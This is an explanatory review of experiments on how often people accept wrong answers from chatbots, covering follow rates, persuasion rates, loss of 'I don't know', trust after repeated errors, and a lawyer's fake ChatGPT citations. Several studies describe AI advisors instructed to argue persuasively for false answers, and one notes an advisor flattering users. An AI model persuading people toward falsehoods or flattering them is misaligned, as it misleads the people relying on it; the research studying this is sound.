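# When people accept wrong answers from AI systems: the effects of age, authority, repetition and embodiment

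## What counts as deferring to a wrong answer, and how is it measured?

People sometimes accept wrong answers from chatbots, voice assistants or robots, even on questions they could have answered correctly on their own. Psychologists and computer scientists study this by having an AI system give a wrong answer and recording how people respond. Participants range from preschool children watching a robot name objects to adults solving puzzles with a chatbot, and the reported rates of acceptance depend heavily on the design of each experiment.

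A New Mexico court case shows this behavior outside the laboratory. A defense lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, then used the output in his brief, which included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters story from September 2026, he had presumed that ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary". The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing. He could have looked for the witnesses in the transcript.

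NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Rates ranged from about one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic objected that the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the web version gave similar results. No voters took part in the tests, so finding out how many people would have believed a wrong deadline would require an experiment with human participants.

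### Believing, going along and obeying

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its answer in place of one's own judgment. This does no harm when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, researchers usually call it overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones.

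Automation bias, an older and narrower idea, is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other available evidence. It covers acting on a wrong output (an error of commission) and failing to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). The lawyer's brief is an error of commission, since the contrary evidence was in his own file. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject and has no other evidence can overrely on it without showing automation bias.

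In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use a stronger term, "cognitive surrender", for cases in which a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as their own. They contrast this with handing a tool one defined task, as people do with a calculator. But a record of answers cannot distinguish someone who stopped thinking from someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, because both enter the same wrong answer. "Deference" is the safer word for most of the data because it describes what people did without implying that they stopped reasoning.

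People can also repeat an answer that they do not believe. Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which a person follows others because their answer seems to be evidence about a hard question, from normative conformity, in which the right answer is plain but the person publicly goes along with others to fit in. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) set out this distinction in *Children conform, adults resist* before testing whether people conform to robots. People may want to fit in even with a machine. Vollmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, which looks a lot like politeness.

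Obeying an instruction is different again, because it doesn't require a change of belief. A visitor may leave a building by the door a robot points to while thinking it a poor choice. There may also be no answer for the visitor to get right or wrong.

To find out which of these has happened, an experimenter can let people answer in private, ask them how sure they are, or repeat the question after the AI has been removed, but many experiments include none of these steps.

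### Answer, take advice, answer again

Much of the research on how adults use advice follows a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and then answers the same question again. Researchers compare the two answers to see whether the participant changed their mind.

For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice:

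weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, an AI system says 600, and the person's second guess is 500. The weight of advice is (500 − 200) / (600 − 200), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value is negative when someone moves away from the advice, above 1 when they overshoot it, and undefined when the advice matches their first guess. The formula doesn't include the true number of coins, so the same 0.75 could reflect a good decision if the jar holds 580 coins or a bad one if it holds 250. A high weight of advice is evidence of deference to a wrong answer only when the researchers know that the advice was wrong.

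A two-choice question leaves no room to move partway, so researchers instead count how often people switch answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used this method with a conversation between the first and second answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers then picked five questions for each student to discuss, for up to five minutes each, with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, true or false. Afterward the student answered again.

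The persuasion rate is the share of disagreements after which a person switches to the advisor's answer. It therefore excludes conversations in which the model argued for the answer the student already had.

Some switches would happen without any persuasion. A student who was guessing the first time may guess the other way the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of such a switch as

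(1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is to imagine that the person sticks to the first answer with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin, which comes down on the other answer half the time. Someone who is certain never switches by chance. Someone with no confidence at all switches half the time.

This baseline affects how a persuasion rate should be interpreted. For the last of the five conversations, Jones and colleagues chose a question on which the student had been least confident, to give persuasion its best chance. Average confidence on those questions was 21%, so the formula gives (1 − 0.21) / 2, or roughly the 40% average baseline they report. A persuasion rate of 60% on those questions would be only 20 percentage points above indecision. The same rate would be far more impressive among people who had been 90%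 confident, because their baseline is 5%.

The formula assumes that people use the slider as intended. On a two-choice question, someone might reasonably enter 50% to mean "I am guessing", and the formula would put their chance of switching at 25% when it should be 50%. The low average on the final questions suggests that most students did not use the slider that way.

### An optional assistant with planted errors

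In ordinary life, people rarely write down an answer before they open a chatbot, and often they do not open one at all. A second design lets participants choose whether to use the chatbot. Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

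In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT embedded in the page, which they could use or ignore. If a participant asked about a puzzle, hidden instructions determined the chatbot's answer. On some puzzles, chosen at random, it gave the correct answer with a short explanation. On the others it gave the tempting wrong answer, just as confidently and also with an explanation. A faulty trial is a question on which researchers have made the AI give a wrong answer, and the follow rate is the share of trials on which a person gives the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave calculate their follow rate only over trials on which the participant consulted the chatbot.

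Yazan and colleagues showed 199 participants a chatbot's answer to each of six multiple-choice questions, whether or not they wanted it. Participants could not move on for ten seconds and had to confirm which option the chatbot had picked. Three of the six answers were wrong. For example, when the question was when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, the chatbot gave either 2009, which is correct, or 2000. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The follow rate in this study covers every trial, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with Shaw and Nave's.

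Both versions are weak because they don't record the answer a participant would give before seeing the AI's. A participant who gives the AI's wrong answer may have given it anyway, and this must happen often with puzzles built around a tempting mistake. In Shaw and Nave's study, people who had no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Comparing them with the group that had the chatbot addresses this weakness by showing how many errors the faulty answers added.

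### Two informants and a new word

Because young children cannot rate their confidence on a slider, developmental psychologists mostly test whom they believe. In the selective trust task, a child first watches two informants name familiar objects. One names them all correctly, while the other gets them all wrong, for instance by calling a dog an apple. Both informants then use the same unfamiliar word for different unfamiliar objects, and the child says which object the word names. Random choices would split evenly, so a group that picks the accurate informant's object well over half the time shows selective trust. In the robot versions of the task, a robot replaces one or both informants.

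Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested whether children choose a reliable speaker's answer because they judge her to be the better source, or only because they pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn more from her. In their study, 42 five-year-olds heard two speakers disagree about a new word before learning which speaker was reliable. Of the 37 children who settled on one object, 29 chose the one named by the speaker who later proved accurate, and 16 of those 29 explained their choice by her reliability. Greater attention during learning cannot account for this result, because the children had no reason to favor either speaker when they heard the new word.

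The task shows how children weigh an informant's track record, meaning how often the informant has been right before. It shows much less about deference to a wrong answer, because the child has no opinion about the new word and the word has no correct meaning outside the game. A child who picks the unreliable robot's object has ignored its record but has not given up something they knew. Results from this task therefore measure something different from adults' follow rates with chatbots, even when both are percentages.

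### Lines on a card

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the classic test of public conformity in 1951. A male college student sat in a group with confederates, people working for the experimenter whom he believed to be fellow participants. The group looked at a line and three comparison lines, one of which was the same length. Each person said aloud which one matched, and the real participant spoke second to last. The confederates answered correctly in 6 of the 18 rounds. In each of the other 12, they all gave the same wrong answer.

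According to Vollmer and colleagues, participants went along with the group on 32% of those 12 critical rounds, and a quarter of participants never did. The 6 neutral rounds are a check, because a participant who was merely nervous or inattentive would make mistakes there too.

Later variations are the best evidence that much of this was public compliance. Participants who wrote their answers down privately tended to resist the group, and a single confederate who disagreed with the others reduced conformity drastically, even by giving a different wrong answer. Making the lines more alike increased conformity, presumably through informational influence, because people rely more on others' answers when they are unsure what they see. The 32% rate is also not fixed. Vollmer and colleagues cite a review of 133 replications in which conformity among adults had fallen since the 1950s.

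Researchers have since replaced the human confederates with robots. These studies measure how willing people are to give an answer in front of others that contradicts what they see, a situation that someone using a chatbot alone seldom faces.

### Three percentages from one experiment

Even within a single design, the reported rate of deference can depend on the denominator. In a hypothetical experiment with 100 trials where the AI is wrong, participants consult it on 50 and give its wrong answer on 40 of those. That is 80% of the trials where they consulted it, but 40% of all the trials. On 20 of the 40, they would have made the same mistake without the AI.

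One researcher divides 40 by 50 and reports that people followed the AI's wrong answer 80% of the time. Another divides 40 by all 100 faulty trials and reports 40%. A third counts only the errors that the AI caused, 20 out of 100, and reports 20%.

All three figures are correct. The 80% covers only people who decided to ask the AI, so it is the relevant figure for someone designing what a chatbot displays. The 40% also includes people who never asked. The 20% is the harm the AI caused, which is the most useful figure for most practical purposes but also the hardest to obtain. Nobody can observe what a person would have answered without the AI, so researchers have to estimate it from a separate group without the AI or from the same people's earlier answers. Comparing people who consulted the AI with people who chose not to would be misleading, because those who asked were probably the ones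 who were stuck.

The estimate also measures only the net effect. If a bad explanation prompts a few participants to think harder and find the right answer, their successes offset some of the errors the AI caused.

### Why a high follow rate can be reasonable

If an assistant answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly and a user alone would answer 50 correctly, following it every time cuts her errors from 50 to 5. Her follow rate on those 5 questions is 100%, so an experiment limited to them would make her seem very credulous. But unless she can easily spot the wrong answers, following the assistant is sensible. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be adaptive or even optimal.

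In their own experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so a participant who copied every one would have scored around 50%, slightly above the 45.8% scored by people working alone. Copying would still have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, and a participant who could tell good answers from bad would have done much better than either. The follow rate on wrong answers is therefore most informative alongside the follow rate on right ones. A wide gap between them shows that people are discriminating, while two high and nearly equal rates show that people are accepting answers whether or not they are correct.

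### From planted errors to daily life

How often AI misleads people in daily life depends on how often they consult it, how often it is wrong when they do, and how often they accept the wrong answer. Errors they would have made anyway don't count. Experiments with planted errors mainly measure acceptance. The researchers set the error rate themselves. Half of the answers were wrong in Yazan and colleagues' study, and all of them were wrong in one condition of Jones and colleagues' experiments.

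Researchers also choose the questions. Jones and colleagues looked for ones that left people unsure, and the 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Unsure people are easier to sway, so such questions raise the rates of deference, as does instructing the model to persuade. But the model sometimes struggled to argue coherently for a false answer, which may have alerted people to the error. A chatbot that makes a mistake in ordinary use may give no such sign.

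A follow rate for logic puzzles need not hold for registration deadlines. Multiplying the invented 80% follow rate by the 13.9% of voting answers that NPR reported as faulty gives about 11%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share of people misled when they ask a chatbot how to vote. Someone who asks when registration closes usually has no other answer in mind, which should make them more likely to accept the chatbot's. But they can also easily check an election office's website, if they choose to.

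## How often do adults follow an AI assistant that is wrong?

Adults who ask a chatbot about a hard question usually accept its answer, even when it is wrong. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot about a puzzle followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These percentages cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, which was about half of them. Shaw described the 79.8% figure as "conditional on chat use" in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

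### What 80% means across all faulty trials

The 359 participants worked in private cubicles at a university laboratory. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but hidden instructions set its answers to the puzzles, so the results depend little on how well GPT-4o could reason.

Participants opened the chat on 54.4% of the puzzles where it gave the right answer and on 52.8% of the faulty trials. The two rates should be similar, since nobody could know what the chatbot would answer before asking. The follow rate over all faulty trials is the share on which people asked, multiplied by the share of those on which they followed:

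0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42

People gave the chatbot's wrong answer on 42 of every 100 faulty trials, consulted it but gave a different answer on 11, and never opened the chat on 47.

People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Faulty answers thus reduced the number of correct answers by about 14 per 100 trials, a third of the 42 trials on which people followed the chatbot. People would probably have gotten most of the other 28 wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the same mistake that people tend to make on these puzzles.

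People scored slightly higher with this unreliable chatbot than without it. Its correct answers raised scores by 25 percentage points and its wrong answers lowered them by 14. About half of its answers were wrong, so people who had it averaged roughly 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people kept using it in the same way, it would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before it lowered scores overall. That threshold applies only to puzzles like these, on which most people do badly without help.

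Participants also rated their confidence once, after the last puzzle. Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it, a difference of 11.7 points. Scores were only about 5 points higher with the chatbot, so the group with the chatbot was more overconfident. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more faulty trials. But nobody told them which answers were right, so they could only have lost confidence by catching the errors themselves.

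### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on the chatbot more when they were short of time. In their second study, 485 people, most of them recruited online, attempted seven puzzles. They could use the chatbot on all but one, which was placed at random among the others. A randomly chosen 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The other 257 had no time limit. The last two rows of the table cover only the 315 regular users, defined as people who opened the chat at least twice.

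| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer, if they opened the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer, if they opened the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

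People followed wrong answers no more often with the time limit than without it. Across all faulty trials, including those in which people did not open the chat, they followed the wrong answer roughly 36% of the time with the limit and 40% without it. The limit did make people less accurate, with or without help. When people under the time limit rejected a wrong answer, they were more than twice as likely to give a different wrong answer as the correct one.

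With the time limit, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. However, Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. A hurried person may also reach the tempting wrong answer without the AI's help, which would still count as following it.

The chatbot was randomly right or wrong on each puzzle. In both conditions, regular users' accuracy was about 60 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. With 30 seconds and an accurate chatbot, they did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. However, regular users were self-selected, and the 170 people who opened the chat once or never scored about the same as people without a chatbot.

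### Answering when "I don't know" is an option

People who get stuck on Shaw and Nave's puzzles can do little but guess or ask, whereas in ordinary life they can also admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an AI system makes people less willing to admit this.

The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model that has learned mostly from text tends to make them up. The model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could choose whether to ask the model, and could decline any question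 by writing "I don't know" or leaving it blank. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and those with it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used pre-recorded answers. Each question had three, and one appeared at random when someone asked the AI. This time people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with it.

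Three further experiments varied whether participants earned or lost money on their answers. The results here are only from the groups paid a flat fee. Across the three experiments, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Combined with the rates of declining to answer, these figures imply that people gave wrong answers to about 45 questions in every 100 without the AI and about 89 with it. Of the 44 additional wrong answers, about 26 correspond to a fall in "I don't know" and 18 to a fall in right answers. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would otherwise have declined.

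Marcoccia and colleagues focused on how often people declined to answer, how accurate they were and how confident they felt, which does not directly show how often they followed the AI. But the AI's 18 recorded answers allow a rough check. One was acceptable (a green turtle), and another was half right. It described a white uniform with dark blue trim, when the real one is white and red, but plain "white" counted as acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on whether the half-right answer was accepted. The groups with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what near-total copying would produce.

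One of the three experiments also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Without the AI, average confidence was 29.6 and accuracy was 28%, so confidence roughly matched accuracy overall. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%.

People said "I don't know" less often with the AI in every experiment, but the size of the drop is less certain. Without the AI, they declined 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with 1% to 6% with it. The 17% comes from the experiment with confidence ratings, which may have encouraged people to guess.

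These experiments also don't show how often a current chatbot would mislead people about films. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. These newer models got most of them right, but all three failed the question about Monica's car, a blue Toyota Aygo.

### Advice on request and advice on display

Participants had to request the AI's answer in the first four of the five experiments, but in the fifth it appeared automatically beside every question, much as an AI summary may appear above search results. Advice shown automatically also reaches people who know the answer and would never have asked for help.

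When advice was displayed automatically and no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%. In the preceding experiment, which was identical except that people had to request the advice, the share declined fell from 32% to 2% and accuracy fell from 28% to about 11%. The results differed so little because people who had to request advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions (88%), leaving few questions on which unrequested advice could have had any effect.

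Showing the AI's answer automatically could matter much more for puzzles like Shaw and Nave's, where people left the chat closed on 47% of the faulty trials. If the wrong answer had always appeared on the page, the follow rate over all faulty trials might have risen from 42% toward 80%. It might have risen much less if people had left the chat closed when they were sure of their own answers. Neither team compared automatic display with a choice to look. Yazan and colleagues made everyone look at the chatbot's answer, but had no group that could choose whether to see it.

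### Planted errors in longer tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in work closer to what people use chatbots for than puzzles and film trivia, which take a minute and have one right answer. They gave 77 people from two universities an assistant built on GPT-4 and up to 15 minutes for each exercise, and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

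In one task, people ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without it. The assistant defended a false ranking, which for the moon put a box of matches third, although experts rank them last. In another task, people summarized a 700-word article about sneezing with an assistant that had altered 11 of the article's facts. In a third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant gave them 20 false details, including wrong admission prices, but they could use a search engine to check.

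People's survival rankings were further from the experts' when they had the assistant than when they worked alone. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues scored each person by the share of planted errors left in the finished work. They used those scores to compare the behavior of people who kept many errors with that of people who kept few, so the study is more informative about habits than about how often adults accept a false detail.

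While planning the trip, people who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once, without editing it. Those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected what they had pasted. People who began the summary task by reading the article carefully also tended to keep fewer errors.

Nine other people in the survival task paused, typed objections and then accepted the assistant's ranking anyway. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good reason to leave the matches behind. Another said they had discussed the disagreements with the assistant, "and it convinced me". These people took their doubts to the system that had made the mistake, and Liu and colleagues had instructed it to stick to its ranking.

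Participants in this study were under more pressure to use the AI than most people are. The instructions told them to complete the tasks with the assistant and warned that careless work might reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues also made the tasks hard enough that people would need help to finish in time. They acknowledge that rapid copying may partly have been a way to manage time. Copied text is therefore not always evidence of misplaced trust in AI.

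### Do people stop reasoning?

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds System 3, which is reasoning that takes place outside the brain in an AI system. Cognitive surrender is one way of using System 3. Another is offloading, in which a person hands over part of a problem and then weighs the result. Shaw and Nave argue that fluent, confident answers encourage surrender by suppressing the doubt that would normally trigger System 2.

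In the three experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of trials, which counted as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but made some other mistake.

This classification assumes much of what the theory is supposed to explain, because people's answers alone cannot show whether they stopped thinking. It counts people as surrendering even if they had already settled on the same wrong answer, and as offloading even if they solved the puzzle first, looked at the chat and ignored it, and so delegated nothing. The problem extends well beyond one paper. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Its table of 18 studies marks all of them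 as examining reliance, six as examining checking and only two as examining doubt. The distinction matters because people can doubt an answer and still rely on it, as Liu's nine objectors did.

If people surrender their judgment to the AI, they should follow right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, even when an error would be easy to catch, and their confidence should rise either way. Shaw and Nave's results fit this fairly well. The follow rates for right and wrong answers differed by 13 percentage points in the first study and by 6 in the second study's group without a time limit. But at least three simpler explanations predict much the same results.

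The most obvious explanation is that people reasonably trust a source that is usually accurate. Suppose a woman expects to get 46% of these puzzles right and believes that the chatbot gets 90% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that only the chatbot is right is 0.90 × 0.54, or 0.486, and the chance that only she is right is 0.10 × 0.46, or 0.046. So when their answers differ, the chatbot is more than ten times as likely as she is to be right. She should follow it and feel more confident afterward. Higher confidence therefore doesn't show whether people are trusting the chatbot reasonably or surrendering their judgment to it.

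If she has worked the puzzle through and is 99% sure of her answer, the odds are eleven to one in her favor (0.10 × 0.99 against 0.90 × 0.01). So if people's trust is reasonable, they will follow a wrong answer when they are unsure and reject it when they have solid grounds for their own. Shaw and Nave could not test this because they did not have people's initial answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because their AI was nearly always wrong. This argument is weak because the participants, unlike the researchers, could only tell that the answers were wrong from what they remembered of the films. Someone whose chatbot at home is usually right about films had good reason to expect the same from this one. Marcoccia and colleagues do note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when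 the AI is usually correct.

Low stakes could explain much of the film results in particular. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, people gain no more by saying "I don't know" than by guessing, and the AI gives them a guess without any effort on their part. If so, people should check more, copy less and decline to answer more often when mistakes have greater consequences. Both teams tried paying people for accuracy, which Shaw and Nave combined with feedback, and deference fell but did not disappear.

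It may also matter whether people can check the answer. Few could work out the color of a cartoon turtle by thinking about it, and participants asked for help often and copied nearly every answer, as we would expect if checking protects people. In that case, people should copy much less when checking is quick. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are easy to check: if the ball costs ten cents and the bat costs a dollar more, the two together cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. Yet people who consulted the chatbot about these puzzles still followed four out of five wrong answers.

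That is probably the best evidence for surrender, but people also often fail to check tempting answers when they have no AI. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and many of those people could have caught the mistake with the same quick sum. The chatbot led to about 14 more wrong answers in every 100.

The accounts differ most clearly over how people would respond to an unreliable assistant. If people follow it because they expect it to be right, they should follow it less after catching several errors, but if they have stopped evaluating its answers, they would miss the errors and follow it as much as before.

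## Do people stop trusting an AI assistant that is wrong every time?

Adults lose trust in an AI assistant that keeps giving wrong answers if they find out it is wrong. If nobody tells them, they may go on following it as readily as an assistant that has been right every time. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an advisor was right in all, half or none of four rounds. The researchers then tested whether people would change an answer on its advice in a fifth round.

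### Choosing the questions

The researchers chose five questions for each participant to discuss, based on how confident the participant had been when first answering them. The selection rule differed between experiments, which affects how to interpret their persuasion rates.

The first four rounds of the first experiment used questions that the student had answered with high confidence (91% on average), two correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers expected people to learn most about an advisor from such questions, because it is memorable to find out that you were confidently wrong and the advisor was right. The advisor argued for the student's own answer in two of the rounds and against it in the other two, so an advisor that was always right agreed with the student as often as one that was always wrong.

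In the fifth round, the advisor always argued against the student's first answer. Experiments 1 and 2 used a question on which the student had been very unsure, and the advisor argued for the truth about half the time. A high persuasion rate in those experiments means that people changed their minds easily, often to the right answer. Experiment 3 used the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Experiment 4 used a question that the student had answered confidently, and about half of those answers were right.

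The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth round. The last column gives an estimate, based on their average confidence, of how often they would have switched without persuasion.

| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2: unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
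| 3: sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
| 3: sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |
| 4: sure, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – | 5% |
| 4: sure, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – | 5% |

### Four wrong answers in a row

In Experiment 1, students learned after each discussion whether their new answer was right, and they used this ground-truth feedback. When the always-right advisor disagreed with them, they switched answers 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth. With the always-wrong advisor, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

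When the students then reached a question they were unsure about, 61% switched to the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four. This is hard to justify. On a two-choice question, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the other answer must be correct. A student who had concluded that the advisor was always wrong would have kept their own answer and become more sure of it. Four errors don't prove that, since someone answering by coin toss would make four in a row one time in sixteen, but an advisor that guesses at random gives no reason to change an answer either.

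Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback. In the fifth round, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 89% of them and the always-right one 90%. This did not match the prediction Jones and colleagues had registered in advance, that students would pick up enough clues over four conversations to trust the always-wrong one less.

These students resisted some of the advisor's false answers but followed the same advisor as soon as they reached a question they were unsure about. In the first four rounds, where they were sure of their answers, they switched in 83% of disagreements with the always-right advisor but only 53% of those with the always-wrong one. Afterward, they rated how often the advisor was incorrect on a seven-point scale, giving the always-right advisor 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt confident enough to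 keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

These students judged individual answers but did not use those judgments to form an overall opinion of the advisor that changed what they did. This fits neither the idea that people stop evaluating an assistant's answers nor the idea that they follow it only as much as its past accuracy justifies.

### Giving up a correct answer

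The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so something other than feedback could have caused the difference in results. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. Persuasion was also much harder in this experiment, because the students were right about the final question and their average confidence was 95%.

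With feedback, 67% of students gave up a correct answer for the always-right advisor's, and 21% did so for the always-wrong advisor's, even though that advisor had been wrong in all four previous rounds. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. The 21% was not significantly above the 3% expected by chance, but the group was small.

The 67% figure is the more worrying one for anyone who uses a good assistant. These students had seen proof four times that the advisor was right, and when it was wrong for the first time, two thirds of them gave up something they knew.

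Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hint began "The correct answer is" and gave the advisor's answer without an explanation. Hints persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversations. The advisor's record mattered for hints too. With feedback, hints from the always-right advisor persuaded 25% of students, and hints from the always-wrong advisor persuaded 6%.

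Jones and colleagues expected track record to matter more in conversation, where an advisor could build a relationship with the student, but they found no reliable sign of this on their main measure. The results better fit a simpler explanation, that people learn whether a source's answers tend to be right, much as they might learn whether a dark cloud means rain. A good argument adds to the effect separately, and flattery may too. Students whose AI advisor flattered them in its first message were more likely to end up agreeing with it, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

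### Does trust start high and only fall?

In Experiment 4, adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. Their final answer matched the AI's in 83% of rounds and the human advisor's in 65%. These percentages include rounds in which the advisor supported the person's first answer, so they do not measure how often the advice changed people's answers.

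The fifth round, in which the advisor always disagreed, gives a clearer comparison. The AI persuaded 90% of people after being right every time and 55% after a mixed record, in which it was wrong half the time. For human advisors the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. The AI with the mixed record was therefore about as persuasive as a person who had always been right.

These human advisors were ordinary participants, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to an expert such as a physics teacher. They argued for an assigned side, which contradicted their own first answer about half the time, and their typical message was a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone whose advisor had been right four times for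 terrible reasons might sensibly give the advisor little credit.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence for the high start is good. In the first round of Experiment 4, before the AI had any record, participants went with its answer in 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisors. In Experiment 2, where students never learned how accurate the advisor was, all three versions of the advisor were nearly as persuasive as the proven advisor of Experiment 1.

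The idea that trust can be lost but not gained has weaker support. A rate of 83% has little room to rise, and it came mostly from rounds in which the AI was defending the truth, whereas in the fifth round it did so only half the time. In a like-for-like comparison by Jones and colleagues, the AI's success rose from 74% in the first round to 90% after a perfect record. That 16-point gain is close in size to the 19-point drop, from 74% to 55%, after a mixed record. The evidence for the gain is fragile, since it was not statistically significant in another version of the analysis.

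Experiment 3 had similar results. Students who learned that their advisor was always right were 29 percentage points easier to persuade than students who had no feedback (67% against 38%), and those who learned that it was always wrong were 27 points harder to persuade (21% against 48%). On questions where people start out skeptical, a confirmed good record may therefore add about as much trust as a bad one removes. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also found that feedback generally increased people's trust in an accurate system over time.

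### Are true answers more persuasive?

People would have some protection even without feedback if false answers were much harder to defend than true ones, but the results on this are mixed. In the first round of Experiments 1 and 2, the advisor won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the fifth round, when students were less sure of their answers, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

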